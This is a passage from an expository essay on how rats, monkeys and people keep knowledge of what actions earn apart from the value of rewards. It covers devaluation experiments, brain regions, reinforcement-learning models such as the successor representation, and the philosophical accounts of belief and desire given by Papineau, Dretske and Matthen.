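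Parkes and Balleine then blocked the amygdala in one hemisphere before the meal, and the insula in the other hemisphere before the test. If rats learn a value with the amygdala and retrieve it with the insula, one hemisphere should have failed to learn the food's new value and the other to retrieve it. As predicted, the rats ignored the devaluation. When they reversed the order, blocking the insula on one side before the meal and the amygdala on the other before the test, the rats chose normally. This order left the amygdala working during the meal and the insula working during the test within the same hemisphere.

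This is strong evidence that the amygdala and insula have different functions, but both functions concern value. The experiment doesn't separate value from knowledge of what the actions earn.

The same is true of the double dissociation that Malvaez and colleagues (2019) found in the connections from the orbitofrontal cortex, just above the eyes, to the amygdala (*Distinct cortical–amygdala projections drive reward value encoding and retrieval*). They trained rats to press a lever for sucrose after only four hours without food, when sucrose was worth little to them. The rats then tasted sucrose after 20 hours without food, with no levers present, and were given an extinction test the next day when they were equally hungry. As in other incentive learning experiments, this one taste made them press much more.

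The experimenters silenced the endings, inside the amygdala, of neurons from either the lateral or the medial part of the orbitofrontal cortex.

| Connection to the amygdala | Silenced while tasting sucrose | Silenced during the test |
|---|---|---|
| From the lateral orbitofrontal cortex | Pressing did not rise (8 rats) | Pressing rose as usual (8 rats) |
| From the medial orbitofrontal cortex | Pressing rose as usual (9 rats) | Pressing rose much less (9 rats) |

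They also produced the effects artificially. When they stimulated the lateral connection while rats with little appetite drank sucrose, the rats pressed more for sucrose the next day, although they were no hungrier. Stimulating it while the rats ate an unrelated food pellet did not increase their pressing for sucrose, so the new value was specific to sucrose. Stimulating the medial connection during the test increased pressing only if the rats had previously tasted sucrose at that level of hunger, as we would expect if this connection helps them retrieve a stored value.

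The stimulation altered what the rats would work for but did not change how fast they licked the sucrose, a common measure of how much they like a taste. This is some evidence against the idea that a food's stored value simply copies the pleasure of eating it.

Malvaez and colleagues also found that blocking receptors in the amygdala during the test reduced pressing, whereas Parkes and Balleine's rats no longer needed those receptors by then. Malvaez and colleagues suggest that the results differ because the rats relied on different kinds of value. Parkes and Balleine's rats had eaten their fill just before the test, which changed the food's value temporarily. Malvaez and colleagues' rats had to recall a value they had learned at least a day earlier. This is plausible, but the experiments also used different measures. Parkes and Balleine measured a choice between two actions, while Malvaez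 and colleagues measured how hard rats worked at one.

### The orbitofrontal cortex in rats, monkeys and people

Rats with damage to the whole orbitofrontal cortex adjust normally when a food they have worked for loses its value. *Functional heterogeneity within the rodent lateral orbitofrontal cortex* extends this finding from food devalued by fullness to food devalued by illness, in an experiment with 32 rats. These results are hard to reconcile with those of Malvaez and colleagues. Perhaps rats need the lateral connection to learn that a food has become better, but not to learn that it has become worse. Permanent damage may also give the rest of the brain time to compensate, which sudden silencing does not.

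Damage to nearby regions in people seems to have a clearer effect. In 2017, Reber and colleagues tested six patients with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, which includes the medial part of the orbitofrontal cortex. *Cortical areas needed for choosing actions based on desires* (Manohar and Akam, 2017) describes the experiment. Participants pressed one key for sweet food and another for savoury food. They then ate as much as they could of one food and returned to the keys, knowing they would later have to eat whatever they earned.

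Healthy people and patients with temporal lobe damage chose the key for the eaten food less often than before. The six patients chose it as often as before, even though they rated that food as less desirable, as everyone else did. They had therefore registered its new value and could report it.

Manohar and Akam point out that the machines still delivered food during the test. Healthy participants could therefore have learned during the test that one key now led to something they didn't want, and the patients may have had general difficulty changing their behaviour. The experimenters could have prevented this learning by delivering the food after the test. But the patients could see from the capsules what each press earned, so forgetting which key went with which food can hardly explain their choices. The damage seems to have left both the value and the knowledge available but disrupted the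 use of value in choosing.

In *Distinct contributions of anterior and posterior orbitofrontal cortex to outcome-guided behavior*, Liu, Porter and colleagues (2025) looked for a separation between knowledge and value in the brains of 48 healthy people. On the first day, participants learned which pictures led to which food smells, some sweet and some savoury. On the second day, they ate a meal that matched one of the smells, then chose between pictures without receiving any smells. Before either the learning or the meal, the experimenters used magnetic pulses to disrupt brain networks centred on the front or the back of the lateral orbitofrontal cortex.

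Disrupting the back network before the meal made people choose more pictures associated with the smell they had tired of, even though they still rated that smell as less pleasant. Disrupting the front network at that point had no detectable effect, and the difference between the two effects was statistically reliable. Disrupting the front network before learning led to worse choices the next day, while disrupting the back network did not reliably do so.

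The result looks like a double dissociation between learning what leads to what and using current values. However, the difference between front and back on the first day was not reliable, so the experiment doesn't show that the front network matters more for learning. The experiment also tested knowledge of what pictures predict, not of what actions cause.

The orbitofrontal cortex, an area linked to value, also seems to help track what actions earn. Rolls (2025), in *Emotion, Motivation, Reasoning, and How Their Brain Systems Are Related*, defends a version of a simpler division of the primate brain, with value in the orbitofrontal cortex and action-outcome learning in the anterior cingulate cortex, a neighbouring area on the brain's inner surface. But *Role of the Perigenual Anterior Cingulate and Orbitofrontal Cortex in Contingency Learning* reports that damage to either area made marmosets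 (small monkeys) keep performing an action after it had stopped making any difference to the juice they received. The value of the juice had not changed, so the monkeys apparently needed the orbitofrontal cortex to keep track of what their action did. *A thalamocortical circuit for updating action-outcome associations* also links the orbitofrontal cortex in rats to revising knowledge of what actions earn. Rats in which the connection between this area and part of the thalamus was disrupted still responded normally to devaluation after their first training.

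### How knowledge and value could meet

If the brain keeps knowledge and value apart, it must combine them before the animal acts. Mannella, Mirolli and Baldassarre built a computer model of how this might happen and used it to reproduce the effects of damage to the amygdala, accumbens core, prelimbic cortex and dorsomedial striatum.

In the model, the amygdala and insula form a single system with a unit for each food. During training, the sight of a lever becomes connected to the unit for the food that follows. Being full of a food inhibits its unit. Suppose the sight of the levers sends an input of 1 to both the pellet unit and the sugar unit, and being full of pellets reduces the pellet unit's input by 0.8. The pellet unit then has an activity of 0.2, and the sugar unit has an activity of 1.

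These signals go to the nucleus accumbens, the lower part of the striatum, which forms a loop with the prelimbic cortex. The loop selects the food with the stronger signal as the goal. Further connections run from that goal, through the cortex and the dorsomedial striatum, to the action that earns it. The model can therefore explain the experiment in which rats pushed one pole in two directions. The sight of the pole activates representations of both foods, fullness suppresses one, and the other activates the push that earns that food.

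There is some evidence for the step from insula to accumbens. Parkes, Bradfield and Balleine (2015), in *Interaction of insular cortex and ventral striatum*, found that rats need these two regions to work together to make choices based on a remembered value. According to a rival theory, the dorsomedial striatum selects goals and the accumbens affects only how vigorously the animal acts. In their 2013 review, Mannella and colleagues object that this doesn't explain why rats need the accumbens to decide which of two levers to press.

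The model treats the amygdala and insula as one system, so it can't explain the difference that Parkes and Balleine found between them. Action-outcome knowledge is also built in, so the model doesn't test how rats acquire it.

More surprisingly, the model uses the same units to represent a food and its value. Which unit is active represents which food the rat expects, and how active it is represents the food's value. Fullness can still change the value without altering any learned connection between lever and food. The model therefore allows facts and values to change independently, and it matches much of the evidence from brain damage.

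### Value or identity?

A rat with a damaged amygdala may fail a devaluation test because it no longer remembers which lever earns which food. If it remembers only that both levers earn something tasty, it could know that it no longer likes pellets and still have no reason to avoid the pellet lever.

*A bidirectional corticoamygdala circuit for the encoding and retrieval of detailed reward memories* cites evidence that rats need the basolateral amygdala for a signal of one particular reward to steer them towards that reward rather than another. In a different experiment, rats first pressed two levers for the same food and then learned that each lever now earned a different food. Blocking receptors in the amygdala during this second stage made the rats insensitive to later devaluation of a food, but blocking them in the insula did not. The rats' amygdalas were working again when the food lost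 its value, so the rats had presumably failed to learn which lever earned which food.

Recordings from single neurons also fail to show a region that represents only value. In *Dynamic coding and sequential integration of multiple reward attributes by primate amygdala neurons*, Grabenhorst and Báez-Mendoza (2025) showed two monkeys one cue for the probability of a reward and another for its size. Some amygdala neurons responded to the reward's probability but not to its size, so they were tracking a fact about the world. Many others responded to both.

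Mixed neurons don't rule out separate representations, though. Suppose one neuron's activity is the probability of a reward plus its value, and another's is the probability minus the value. If the probability is 0.8 and the value is 0.5, their activities are 1.3 and 0.3. Adding them gives 1.6, twice the probability, and subtracting them gives 1, twice the value. Other brain areas could therefore recover either quantity, and each could change without the other. But destroying either neuron would disrupt the representation of both quantities, so an experimenter who looked only at the effects of damage would wrongly conclude that the brain doesn't distinguish them.

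Evidence from brain damage can also mislead in the other direction, because losing one region changes activity in others. *Prefrontal cortex interactions with the amygdala in primates* describes recordings from the orbitofrontal cortex of macaques before and after the experimenters destroyed the amygdala. Fewer orbitofrontal neurons signalled how much reward to expect afterwards. If a monkey made poor choices after losing its amygdala, the changes in its orbitofrontal cortex might be the cause.

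Computational models offer another way to separate value from learning about actions. *A synaptic mechanism for encoding the learned value of action-derived safety* reports an experiment in which animals learned to avoid something unpleasant. Silencing an input from the thalamus to the accumbens just after each success slowed their progress. In the model that best fitted their behaviour, this was due to a lower value for safety rather than slower learning about the action. But exciting the same input raised the estimated value and also slowed the estimated learning, so the input doesn't seem to affect value alone. These estimates depend on the model being right.

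### What would settle it

Losing a food's value should affect every action that earns the food, whereas losing knowledge should affect only the actions whose results the rat failed to learn. To use this difference, experimenters could teach rats two pairs of actions, each with one action for pellets and one for sugar. Later they would devalue the pellets and test both pairs in extinction. At one of two stages, they would temporarily silence a region they suspect handles either knowledge or value. If the brain has separate machinery for each, the results should look like this.

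| Region silenced | While learning the second pair | While pellets lose their value |
|---|---|---|
| Region for knowledge | Rats avoid the pellet action in the first pair only | Rats avoid the pellet action in both pairs |
| Region for value | Rats avoid the pellet action in both pairs | Rats avoid the pellet action in neither pair |

The rats would also need to show that they could still tell pellets from sugar. Otherwise, they might have failed with both pairs because they had attached the new value to the wrong food, or to food in general.

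The basolateral amygdala as a whole probably wouldn't fit the bottom row, since blocking it while rats learned which lever earned which food made them fail later, but smaller groups of its neurons might. The lateral connection studied by Malvaez and colleagues is a promising candidate, because pairing its stimulation with one food changed that food's worth, while pairing it with another food left pressing unaffected. Nobody has yet shown that rats can still learn what their actions earn when this connection is silenced.

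## Which computations keep facts and values apart?

Silencing a region of a rat's brain can show that the rat needs it, but not what the region computes. To describe the computations, neuroscientists use ideas from reinforcement learning, the branch of computer science that studies how an agent can learn from experience which actions earn the most reward. Its methods differ in what the agent stores, so we can predict which changes each kind of agent will cope with.

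### States, actions and rewards

*Predictive representations* (Carvalho, Tomov and colleagues, 2024) describes the standard framework, in which an agent is always in some state, such as standing at the start of a maze, and chooses one of the actions available there. The transition probability T(s′ | s, a) is the chance that taking action a in state s leads to state s′. The reward R(s) is a number for how good it is to be in state s, and is zero for most states. In this framework, the transition probabilities are the facts and the rewards express what the agent cares about.

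"Value" has a narrower technical meaning here. The value of an action, Q(s, a), is the total reward the agent can expect after taking action a in state s. It depends on both which states the action leads to and how rewarding they are, so it mixes facts with rewards. If a lever press has a 0.8 chance of producing a pellet worth 5 units of reward, the value of pressing is 0.8 × 5 = 4.

Later rewards usually count for less. The agent multiplies a reward by a discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, once for each step of delay. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 10 counts for 8.1 after a delay of two steps.

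### What each learner stores

An agent that uses model-based control learns the transition probabilities and the rewards, and computes the value of an action when it needs to choose:

Q(s, a) = Σ T(s′ | s, a) × [R(s′) + γV(s′)]

The sum runs over every state s′ that might come next, and V(s′) is the value of the best action available there. To find V(s′), the agent has to apply the same formula to s′, then to the states that might follow it, and so on. This can take a lot of time and memory.

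An agent that uses model-free control stores a single number for each action in each state. After every step, it compares that number with what happened and corrects it by a fraction η, the learning rate:

prediction error = R(s′) + γV(s′) − Q(s, a)

new Q(s, a) = old Q(s, a) + η × prediction error

Here V(s′) is the highest number the agent has already stored for s′. The transition probabilities no longer appear, because the agent uses whichever state came next and keeps no record of it. Bursts of activity in dopamine neurons resemble this prediction error, which is one reason many neuroscientists think the brain learns this way.

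The successor representation, which Peter Dayan introduced in 1993, stores a table of the states the agent can expect to visit. Each entry M(s, a, s′) is the expected number of future visits to s′ after taking action a in state s, with later visits discounted. The agent multiplies these entries by the rewards and adds up the results:

Q(s, a) = Σ M(s, a, s′) × R(s′)

It can learn the table from prediction errors too, but these errors are about which states it visits, not how much reward it gets.

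*Reward Bases* shows how this table relates to the transition probabilities. Let T be the table of one-step transitions between states, given how the agent usually behaves, and let R and V list the reward and value of every state. If we include the reward in the current state, then

V = R + γTR + γ²T²R + … = (I + γT + γ²T² + …)R = MR

where I is the identity matrix, which leaves R unchanged. Everything inside the brackets is a fact, so an agent that stores M can replace R and get new values at once. But M has already combined all the individual steps. If one step changes, many entries in M become wrong, and the agent can't correct them by changing a single number.

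### One maze, two changes

Suppose a rat starts at a junction. Turning left leads to room A, which contains pellets worth 10, and turning right leads to room B, which contains sucrose worth 6. To keep the arithmetic simple, we assume that nothing happens by chance and that γ = 1. We also treat eating pellets and drinking sucrose as states in their own right. After plenty of training, the rows of the successor table for the two turns look like this.

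| Action at the junction | Room A | Room B | Pellets | Sucrose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turn left | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Turn right | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The rooms themselves have no reward, so turning left is worth 1 × 10 = 10 and turning right is worth 1 × 6 = 6. The other two learners arrive at the same values, and all three turn left.

Now the experimenter makes pellets disgusting outside the maze, so they are worth 0. The model-based learner works through the steps again: left leads to A, A contains pellets, and pellets are worth 0. The successor learner multiplies its old table by the new reward and gets 1 × 0 = 0. Both now turn right, but the model-free learner still has 10 stored for turning left, so it turns left.

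For the other change, we start again with a fully trained rat that likes both foods. The experimenter swaps the contents of the rooms and puts the rat directly into each room, so that it finds sucrose in A and pellets in B without starting from the junction. The model-based learner updates two transitions and calculates that turning left is now worth 6 and turning right 10. The successor learner updates its predictions for the rooms but not its rows for the two turns, so it still predicts that left leads to pellets. The model-free learner updates the numbers stored for the rooms, but not those for the turns.

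| Learner | Left and right after training | After pellets lose their worth | After the rooms swap contents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model-based | 10 and 6 | 0 and 6 | 6 and 10 |
| Successor representation | 10 and 6 | 0 and 6 | 10 and 6 |
| Model-free | 10 and 6 | 10 and 6 | 10 and 6 |

The mistaken learners can recover once they run the maze from the junction again, but slowly. For example, suppose the model-free learner has a learning rate of 0.1 and the disgusting pellets are still in room A after devaluation. On the first run it turns left and enters the room, whose stored value is still 10, so the value of turning left does not change. The room's value falls to 9 only when the learner eats. On the second run the value of turning left drops to 9.9. It takes 14 runs for that value to fall below 6, at which point the learner prefers to turn right.

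### What devaluation leaves open

A rat that turns right, away from the pellets, once they have lost their value must store that value separately from its knowledge of how to get them. But it need not store the individual links, such as "left leads to A" and "A contains pellets", that would let it work out the effect of a change anywhere along the route. Tolman and Gleitman's rats avoided the dark end of a maze after receiving shocks in another dark room, but this doesn't show whether they stored such links either. Only the value of darkness had changed, so a successor table would have produced the same behaviour as a full model.

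The usual contingency degradation procedure does not fill the gap, even though it changes what an action achieves without changing the food's value. The rat presses the lever while the experimenter delivers free food, so it can update its predictions for pressing from direct experience. Musial, Hall-McMaster and colleagues (2026) point out in *The successor representation in high-risk drinking and alcohol-related contexts* that an agent using the successor representation would look goal-directed in this test as well as in devaluation.

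To detect a full causal model, the experimenter has to change a later link and let the animal discover the change without starting from the beginning. Russek, Momennejad and colleagues (2017), in *Predictive representations can link model-based reinforcement learning to model-free mechanisms*, simulated two of Tolman's maze problems that do this. In the first, the agent explored a maze and was then placed repeatedly at a spot that now held a reward. From the start, the successor learner then immediately took the shortest path to the reward. In the second, a barrier blocked the agent's usual route, and the agent learned this only by being placed next to it. Back at the start, the successor learner headed for the barrier instead of taking the detour, and no choice of settings fixed this. They cite early evidence that animals can solve such detours, so the basic successor representation probably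 can't explain everything animals do.

The successor learner's failure in the swapped maze also depends on how it divides up the world. If it represented only the rooms, with a reward of 10 for room A and 6 for room B, it would learn the new rewards when placed in the rooms after the swap, and would correctly turn right. But it would fail the devaluation test, because making pellets disgusting elsewhere would not change the reward it had assigned to room A. A model-based learner with the same coarse states would fail that test too. So an animal that passes a devaluation test must represent the food separately from its location, whichever method the animal uses.

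### Do people learn new rewards more easily than new routes?

*Toward the Emergence of Intelligent Control* describes how Ida Momennejad and colleagues tested people on both kinds of change in 2017. Participants saw two sequences of three images, each followed by a different reward. They then saw the sequences again, starting from the second image. In one condition, the rewards had swapped places. In the other, the third images had swapped places, but each was still followed by its original reward. Finally, participants chose between the two first images, which they had not seen since the original training.

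If the sequences originally earned 10 and 1, both changes make the first image of the poorer sequence worth 10. A model-based learner should therefore do equally well in both conditions, and a model-free learner should fail both. Participants had some success with both changes but did better when the rewards had changed. We would expect this if they relied partly on a successor representation and partly on a full model.

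Another possibility is that people use a full model but learn new rewards faster than new transitions. Researchers can try to tell these explanations apart because a successor table depends on the agent's policy, its usual way of choosing. Suppose room A had two dishes, one with pellets worth 10 and one empty, and the rat always went to the pellets. Its table would predict one visit to the pellets and none to the other dish. If the rat later woke up beside the other dish and found food worth 20 there, it would still value turning left at 1 × 10 + 0 × 20 = 10. A model-based learner would work out that turning left could now get it 20, even if it was slow to learn transitions, because no transition had changed.

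Musial and colleagues included this test in an online experiment with 520 people who drank alcohol, half of them at risky levels. Participants chose routes through a ten-state environment in a virtual bar or apartment to collect drinks or money. They completed 24 trials from the first state, then nine from later states, where they encountered any changes. They then completed five test trials from the first state without feedback.

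The odds that participants switched to the newly best route were about 25 times higher after a change in reward than after a change in transitions. After a change in transitions, the 130 low-risk drinkers in the apartment were no more likely to switch than in a control condition, where the best route stayed the same and switching was a mistake. Momennejad and colleagues found a weaker version of this pattern.

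But participants also did well when a large reward appeared in a state they had hardly visited, which an ordinary successor table would not let them do. Musial and colleagues suggest that people may build a table as if they chose at random, so that it includes places they later avoided. They may build it from the first four trials, which forced them to try every route. This model fitted the choices somewhat better than a full model that learns transitions slowly, especially when combined with some model-free learning. Participants also responded about 47 milliseconds faster after transition changes than after reward changes, although a planner would still have to work through the steps.

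These comparisons are suggestive, but Musial and colleagues developed the random-choice model after seeing the results, and they accept that the data do not rule out the slow model-based learner. They propose giving people more experience of the changed transitions, still without starting from the first state. With this experience, a slow model-based learner would gradually improve, but a successor learner would not. Whichever explanation is right, people adapted to new rewards much more readily than to new transitions, so the two can change separately, at least in these tasks.

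People's reaction times to sequences of events also provide evidence for a successor representation. *Trial-by-trial learning of successor representations in human behavior* (2025) found that these times were best fitted by a mixture of successor learning and a simpler prediction based on recent events. The successor learning seemed to rely mostly on eligibility traces, temporary records of recently visited states that let one event update the predictions for all of them. Eligibility traces would speed up learning when a rat runs through the whole maze, but would not help when the experimenter puts it straight into room A, because it has not just come from the junction.

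### Choosing between a planner and a store of values

If a brain has both model-based and model-free control, it needs some way to choose between them when they disagree. Daw, Niv and Dayan proposed in *Uncertainty-based competition between prefrontal and dorsolateral striatal systems for behavioral control* (2005) that it uses whichever estimate is more certain. In their model, each controller tracks the uncertainty in its estimate of an action's value, measured as a variance. If the model-based controller estimates the value at 0.2 with a variance of 0.02, and the model-free controller estimates it at 0.9 with a variance of 0.01, the agent uses 0.9, even if 0.2 is correct.

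Early in training, the planner's value estimates are more certain than the model-free controller's, because the planner can use each new experience to re-evaluate every action that might lead to the same situation. Model-free values take longer to settle, since information about the food passes back only one step at a time. With more training, both sets of estimates become more certain, but never completely, because the world might change and make old experience irrelevant. Daw and colleagues also assume that each extra step of planning adds noise. A lever press is two steps from the food, so this noise eventually makes the planner's estimate of its value less certain than the model-free one. Pressing then becomes insensitive to devaluation, as it did in Adams's overtrained rats.

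The model also explains some exceptions. Going to the food tray is only one step from the food, so the planner still controls it. When rats learn two actions for two different foods, their experience is divided between the actions. This impairs the model-free controller more than the planner, and even well-practised actions stay sensitive to devaluation. This might help explain why days of training failed to produce habits in people who pressed keys for two snacks. The evidence on trays is weaker, because in the experiment that Daw and colleagues cite, overtrained rats' tray visits were reliably sensitive to devaluation only when the experimenters pooled normal rats with two groups that had brain damage.

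Studies of brain damage give the proposal some support. Rats with damage to the dorsolateral striatum, the outer part of the upper striatum, stay sensitive to devaluation even after overtraining, as if only the planner were left. Damage to several of the regions that goal-directed choice depends on has the opposite effect. These results are evidence that there are two controllers, but they do not show that uncertainty decides between them. The model also depends heavily on the assumption that planning is noisy. Without it, the planner would remain the more certain of the two even about the lever, and the model would never produce a habit.

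Keramati, Dezfouli and Piray (2011), in *Speed/Accuracy Trade-Off between the Habitual and the Goal-Directed Processes*, think time matters more. In their model, the agent plans only when the expected benefit of knowing an action's true value exceeds the reward it could have earned in the meantime. Suppose the stored values are 6 for left and 5 for right, but there is a 20 per cent chance that right is really worth 9. Finding this out would gain the agent 3, so the expected benefit of planning is 0.2 × 3 = 0.6. If planning takes two seconds and the agent usually earns 0.5 a second, it would give up 1 by planning, so it shouldn't plan. If it usually earns only 0.2 a second, it would give up 0.4, so it should.

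This fits the behaviour of rats in a T-maze, which pause at the junction and look both ways, but do so less after long training. It also gives a different reason why rats with two actions remain sensitive to devaluation. If the actions have equal values, more information could always change which one looks better, so planning stays worthwhile. Experimenters could compare the theories by training rats extensively on two actions, one of which earns much better food, and making sure that they practise both equally. Keramati and colleagues' model predicts that the rats will stop planning because the better action is obvious, whereas Daw and colleagues' model predicts that they will keep planning because their experience is spread about as thinly across the two actions as before.

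Daw and colleagues offer another explanation of why incentive learning requires tasting the food in the new need state. The planner's estimate of the food's worth may already be good, but too uncertain for the planner to take over until the rat tastes the food. If so, a rat without a working model-free controller should adjust its pressing without tasting the food first, whereas on Dickinson and Balleine's account it should still need the taste. Daw and colleagues' explanation is harder to reconcile with experiments in which thirsty rats had learned both a lever press and a chain pull. Two actions with two outcomes should favour the planner, so the change of need would have to create enough uncertainty to cancel this advantage.

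### Are these the same as goal-directed action and habit?

Daw and colleagues identify model-based control with goal-directed action and model-free control with habit. Model-free control and habit are both insensitive to devaluation, which supports the second identification. But a model-free learner stores how good each action has been, whereas Miller, Shenhav and Ludvig think habits store no value at all. The successor representation relies on stored predictions, as habits rely on stored tendencies, but it responds at once when an outcome loses its value. *Rigid reduced successor representation as a potential mechanism for addiction* therefore describes the behaviour this representation produces as intermediate between goal-directed and habitual.

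A model-free learner could also pass a devaluation test if it had time to rehearse. Russek and colleagues describe Richard Sutton's Dyna method, in which an agent replays remembered or imagined steps between real ones and updates its stored values as if the replayed steps had just happened. In our maze, 14 replays of turning left, entering room A and eating pellets would make the rat turn right, if the replays used the pellets' new worth. The number that controlled the turn would still mix facts with rewards, but the rat would need to keep the two apart elsewhere to produce the replays. An experimenter might detect replay by testing some rats immediately after devaluation and others after a rest.

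The two kinds of control are also hard to assign to separate brain systems. Dopamine neurons project to both the dorsomedial and the dorsolateral striatum, and studies of people suggest that dopamine contributes to model-based choice, even though standard model-based planning doesn't use a model-free prediction error. Russek and colleagues propose that both parts of the striatum learn values in the same way but from different inputs. The dorsolateral part would receive information about the current state, and the dorsomedial part predictions of future states from the prefrontal cortex or hippocampus. If they are right, goal-directed and habitual behaviour differ mainly in which facts reach the striatum, rather than in how the brain attaches value to them.

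## Are these states beliefs and desires in the philosopher's sense?

A rat could pass a devaluation test by using a full causal model, a successor table or something simpler, so the test does not show what form the rat's knowledge takes. Dickinson thinks the rat reasons much as a person might, combining a belief that pulling the chain causes sucrose to arrive with a desire for sucrose, and inferring that it should pull the chain. Several philosophers accept these experiments but describe the belief, the desire or the inference differently.

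### An inference without sentences

In *Human Minds*, Papineau agrees that the rat draws an inference. But he takes Dickinson to mean that the rat manipulates sentence-like representations, and he sees no need to posit these.

In Papineau's view, any animal with drives such as hunger already represents simple causal facts. For example, a fish may snap at small moving things when it is hungry because its ancestors got food that way. The biological purpose of its hunger is to produce behaviour that gets food. The tendency to snap serves that purpose only if snapping at small moving things brings food, and for Papineau this is enough for the tendency to represent that fact. This approach, called teleosemantics, holds that what a state represents depends on the conditions under which it serves its biological purpose.

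An animal that stores facts only in this way can't use them very flexibly. Papineau imagines a primate that shakes apple trees when it is hungry and throws apples at predators when it feels threatened. If a predator appears and no apples are within reach, the primate won't shake a tree to get some, because only hunger triggers shaking.

Dickinson and Dawson's rats seem to have escaped this limit. Once they had drunk sucrose while thirsty, they favoured the chain in that state, although pulling it had never quenched their thirst. Papineau's explanation has four steps:

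1. During training, sucrose regularly comes just before relief from hunger. The rat therefore comes to want sucrose itself, just as an animal can come to want to pass a landmark on the way to its feeding place.
2. When the rat wants sucrose and pulls the chain, the sucrose acts as a reward. This strengthens a tendency to pull the chain whenever the rat wants sucrose.
3. Later, away from the chain, the rat drinks sucrose while thirsty and feels less thirsty. From then on, thirst makes it want sucrose.
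4. Back in the chamber, thirst triggers the desire for sucrose, and this desire triggers pulling.

The two learned tendencies function as premises. One carries the information that pulling the chain brings sucrose, and the other that sucrose quenches thirst. Together they make the rat pull the chain when it is thirsty, which amounts to concluding that pulling is a way to quench thirst.

But a hungry rat in training presumably wants both sucrose and pellets when it pulls the chain. If each reward strengthened the link from every active desire to the action that earned it, both desires would come to trigger both actions, and a thirsty rat would have no reason to favour the chain. So each reward must strengthen only the link from the desire it satisfies. Papineau accepts that the rat has to remember which action brought sucrose in particular. He and Dickinson therefore disagree more about how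 the rat stores this knowledge than about what it knows.

### Could an experiment decide?

On Papineau's account, the rat learns what the chain produces because it already wants the product. Experimenters could test this with outcomes the rat doesn't care about, such as a click when it presses a lever and a flash of light when it pulls a chain. After the rat has experienced both, they would take away the lever and chain and repeatedly follow the click with food. They would then return the lever and chain, which would no longer produce anything.

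If the rat favours the lever, it must have learned before the click was a reward that pressing the lever made the click. The experimenters would have to check that the rats had not already been working for clicks and flashes, since animals may find new sights and sounds mildly rewarding.

A 1929 maze study by Blodgett suggests that rats can learn in this way (described in Shea, Krug and Tobler 2008, *Conceptual representations in goal-directed decision making*). Blodgett let rats explore a maze that contained no food. Once these rats had found food in the maze, they went straight to it on their next run, whereas rats that had not explored the maze beforehand needed several runs to learn the way.

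The exploring rats might have found each turn rewarding out of curiosity, but turns into dead ends would have been as rewarding as turns towards the place where food later appeared. Papineau could suppose that the rats acquired a separate desire for each place in the maze, but if each desire were linked to the turns that lead to that place, the rats would have something very like a map.

A clear success with the click and the flash could show that rats learn without reward what their actions do, but not whether they store this knowledge in sentence-like representations. A successor table would also record that pressing produces a click, and could use the click's new value at once.

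### How an indicator becomes a belief

Reward plays an even larger part in the theory Fred Dretske developed in his 1988 book *Explaining Behavior*. He considers a rat that gets food for pressing a bar, but only when a light is on, and wants to explain how a state that already registers the light comes to control the pressing.

Suppose the light is on half the time, every press in the light earns a pellet worth 5, and presses in the dark earn nothing. Under the earlier learning rule, the rat's tendency to press rises towards 5 in the light and falls towards 0 in the dark. If the rat could instead rely only on an internal state that registers the hum of a fan, which is unrelated to the light, half its presses would earn a pellet whether or not the fan was running, so its tendency to press would settle at around 2.5 in both cases.

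The state that registers the light comes to control pressing because it indicates the light. For Dretske, this makes it a belief. Its function is now to indicate the light, so it can be wrong, for example if a reflection sets it off.

The pellets have this effect only if the rat is hungry. Dretske treats the desire for food as the internal state that makes the animal receptive to food as a reward. Learning connects this desire to the indicator, because the indicator comes to control pressing only when pressing brings something the desire has made rewarding.

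But the incentive learning experiments suggest that receptivity to a reward can change without affecting action. In the study by Lopez and colleagues, rats that had drunk a solution only when thirsty kept pressing for it when they were no longer thirsty, even though it was now less rewarding to them. To explain this, Dretske would need to add to his account an incentive value stored from earlier rewards.

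### Unlearned and novel actions

Dretske does not count an inborn reaction as action based on belief. A moth may swerve when an internal signal registers an approaching bat, but the signal controls its wings because natural selection favoured its ancestors, not because of anything the moth has learned. Papineau rejects this distinction because he thinks an inborn tendency and a learned one can have the same structure and represent the same fact.

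If two fish had identical nervous systems, but one had learned to snap at moving things and the other was born doing it, they would behave the same way in every later test. On Dretske's theory, only the first has a belief, but knowing which fish has it would not help a biologist predict what either will do next. The difference matters only if beliefs are supposed to explain how an animal came to act as it does.

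Novel actions are a problem for Dretske too. The thirsty rats pulled a chain that had never relieved their thirst, so reward can't have trained the connection between thirst and pulling the chain. A defender of Dretske could borrow Papineau's explanation, in which reward trains each link separately and the combination is new. That explanation seems harder to apply to an animal that learns by watching others.

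Papineau describes a 1998 experiment in which Akins and Zentall trained Japanese quail either to peck a treadle or to step on it. Other quail watched, and copied the action only if they had also seen the trained bird get food. The watching birds had never earned food from the treadle themselves, so they seemed to have learned by watching that the action led to food.

In 2001, however, Dorrance and Zentall found that quail copied the action only if they had been hungry while watching. Being hungry later, when they could use the treadle themselves, was not enough. A bird that had stored the fact that pecking brings food should have been able to use it whenever it became hungry.

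Papineau suggests that a hungry quail gets a faint satisfaction from seeing another bird eat, and that this rewards its own tendency to copy. Alternatively, because quail usually eat together, the sight of another bird feeding may itself have become rewarding. Either explanation would let Dretske keep reward as the link between belief and action. But quail that aren't hungry may just pay less attention to food. Experimenters could test this by checking whether these quail had learned something else from the scene, such as where the food appeared. If they had, inattention would be a less likely explanation.

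### Is hunger a desire?

Dretske would count hunger as a desire for food, because it makes food rewarding. Butlin (2017), in *Why Hunger is not a Desire*, sharply distinguishes desires from basic drives such as hunger, partly because incentive learning experiments show that the two influence action differently. As Matthen summarises the argument, hunger has a more indirect role than a desire would, because it changes what the animal finds rewarding. On this view, a rat presses the lever because it desires pellets, and hunger affects that desire by making pellets good to eat.

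Matthen thinks hunger has both main features of a desire. It motivates us to act without help from any other state, and satisfying it is a reward, so we learn to repeat whatever led to the food. Suppose it is one o'clock and you have had only coffee since breakfast time. Normally you would notice your hunger and eat. If you were absorbed in a difficult paper, you might not notice it and so not eat. If you had to examine a doctoral student, you would want to eat but decide to wait. Matthen argues that a compulsion or a habit, such as snacking in front of the television, would not depend on awareness in this way. He sees a similar pattern in his dog, which eats when hungry unless something distracts it or its training tells it to wait.

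Hunger also doesn't simply measure how much energy the body needs. According to Matthen, we get hungry at our usual mealtimes, when we smell delicious food, and when we believe, rightly or wrongly, that our last meal was smaller than usual. No single fact about the body is true in all these cases. Matthen therefore rejects the idea that hunger is a factual report that produces action only when combined with a desire, such as the desire to be healthy.

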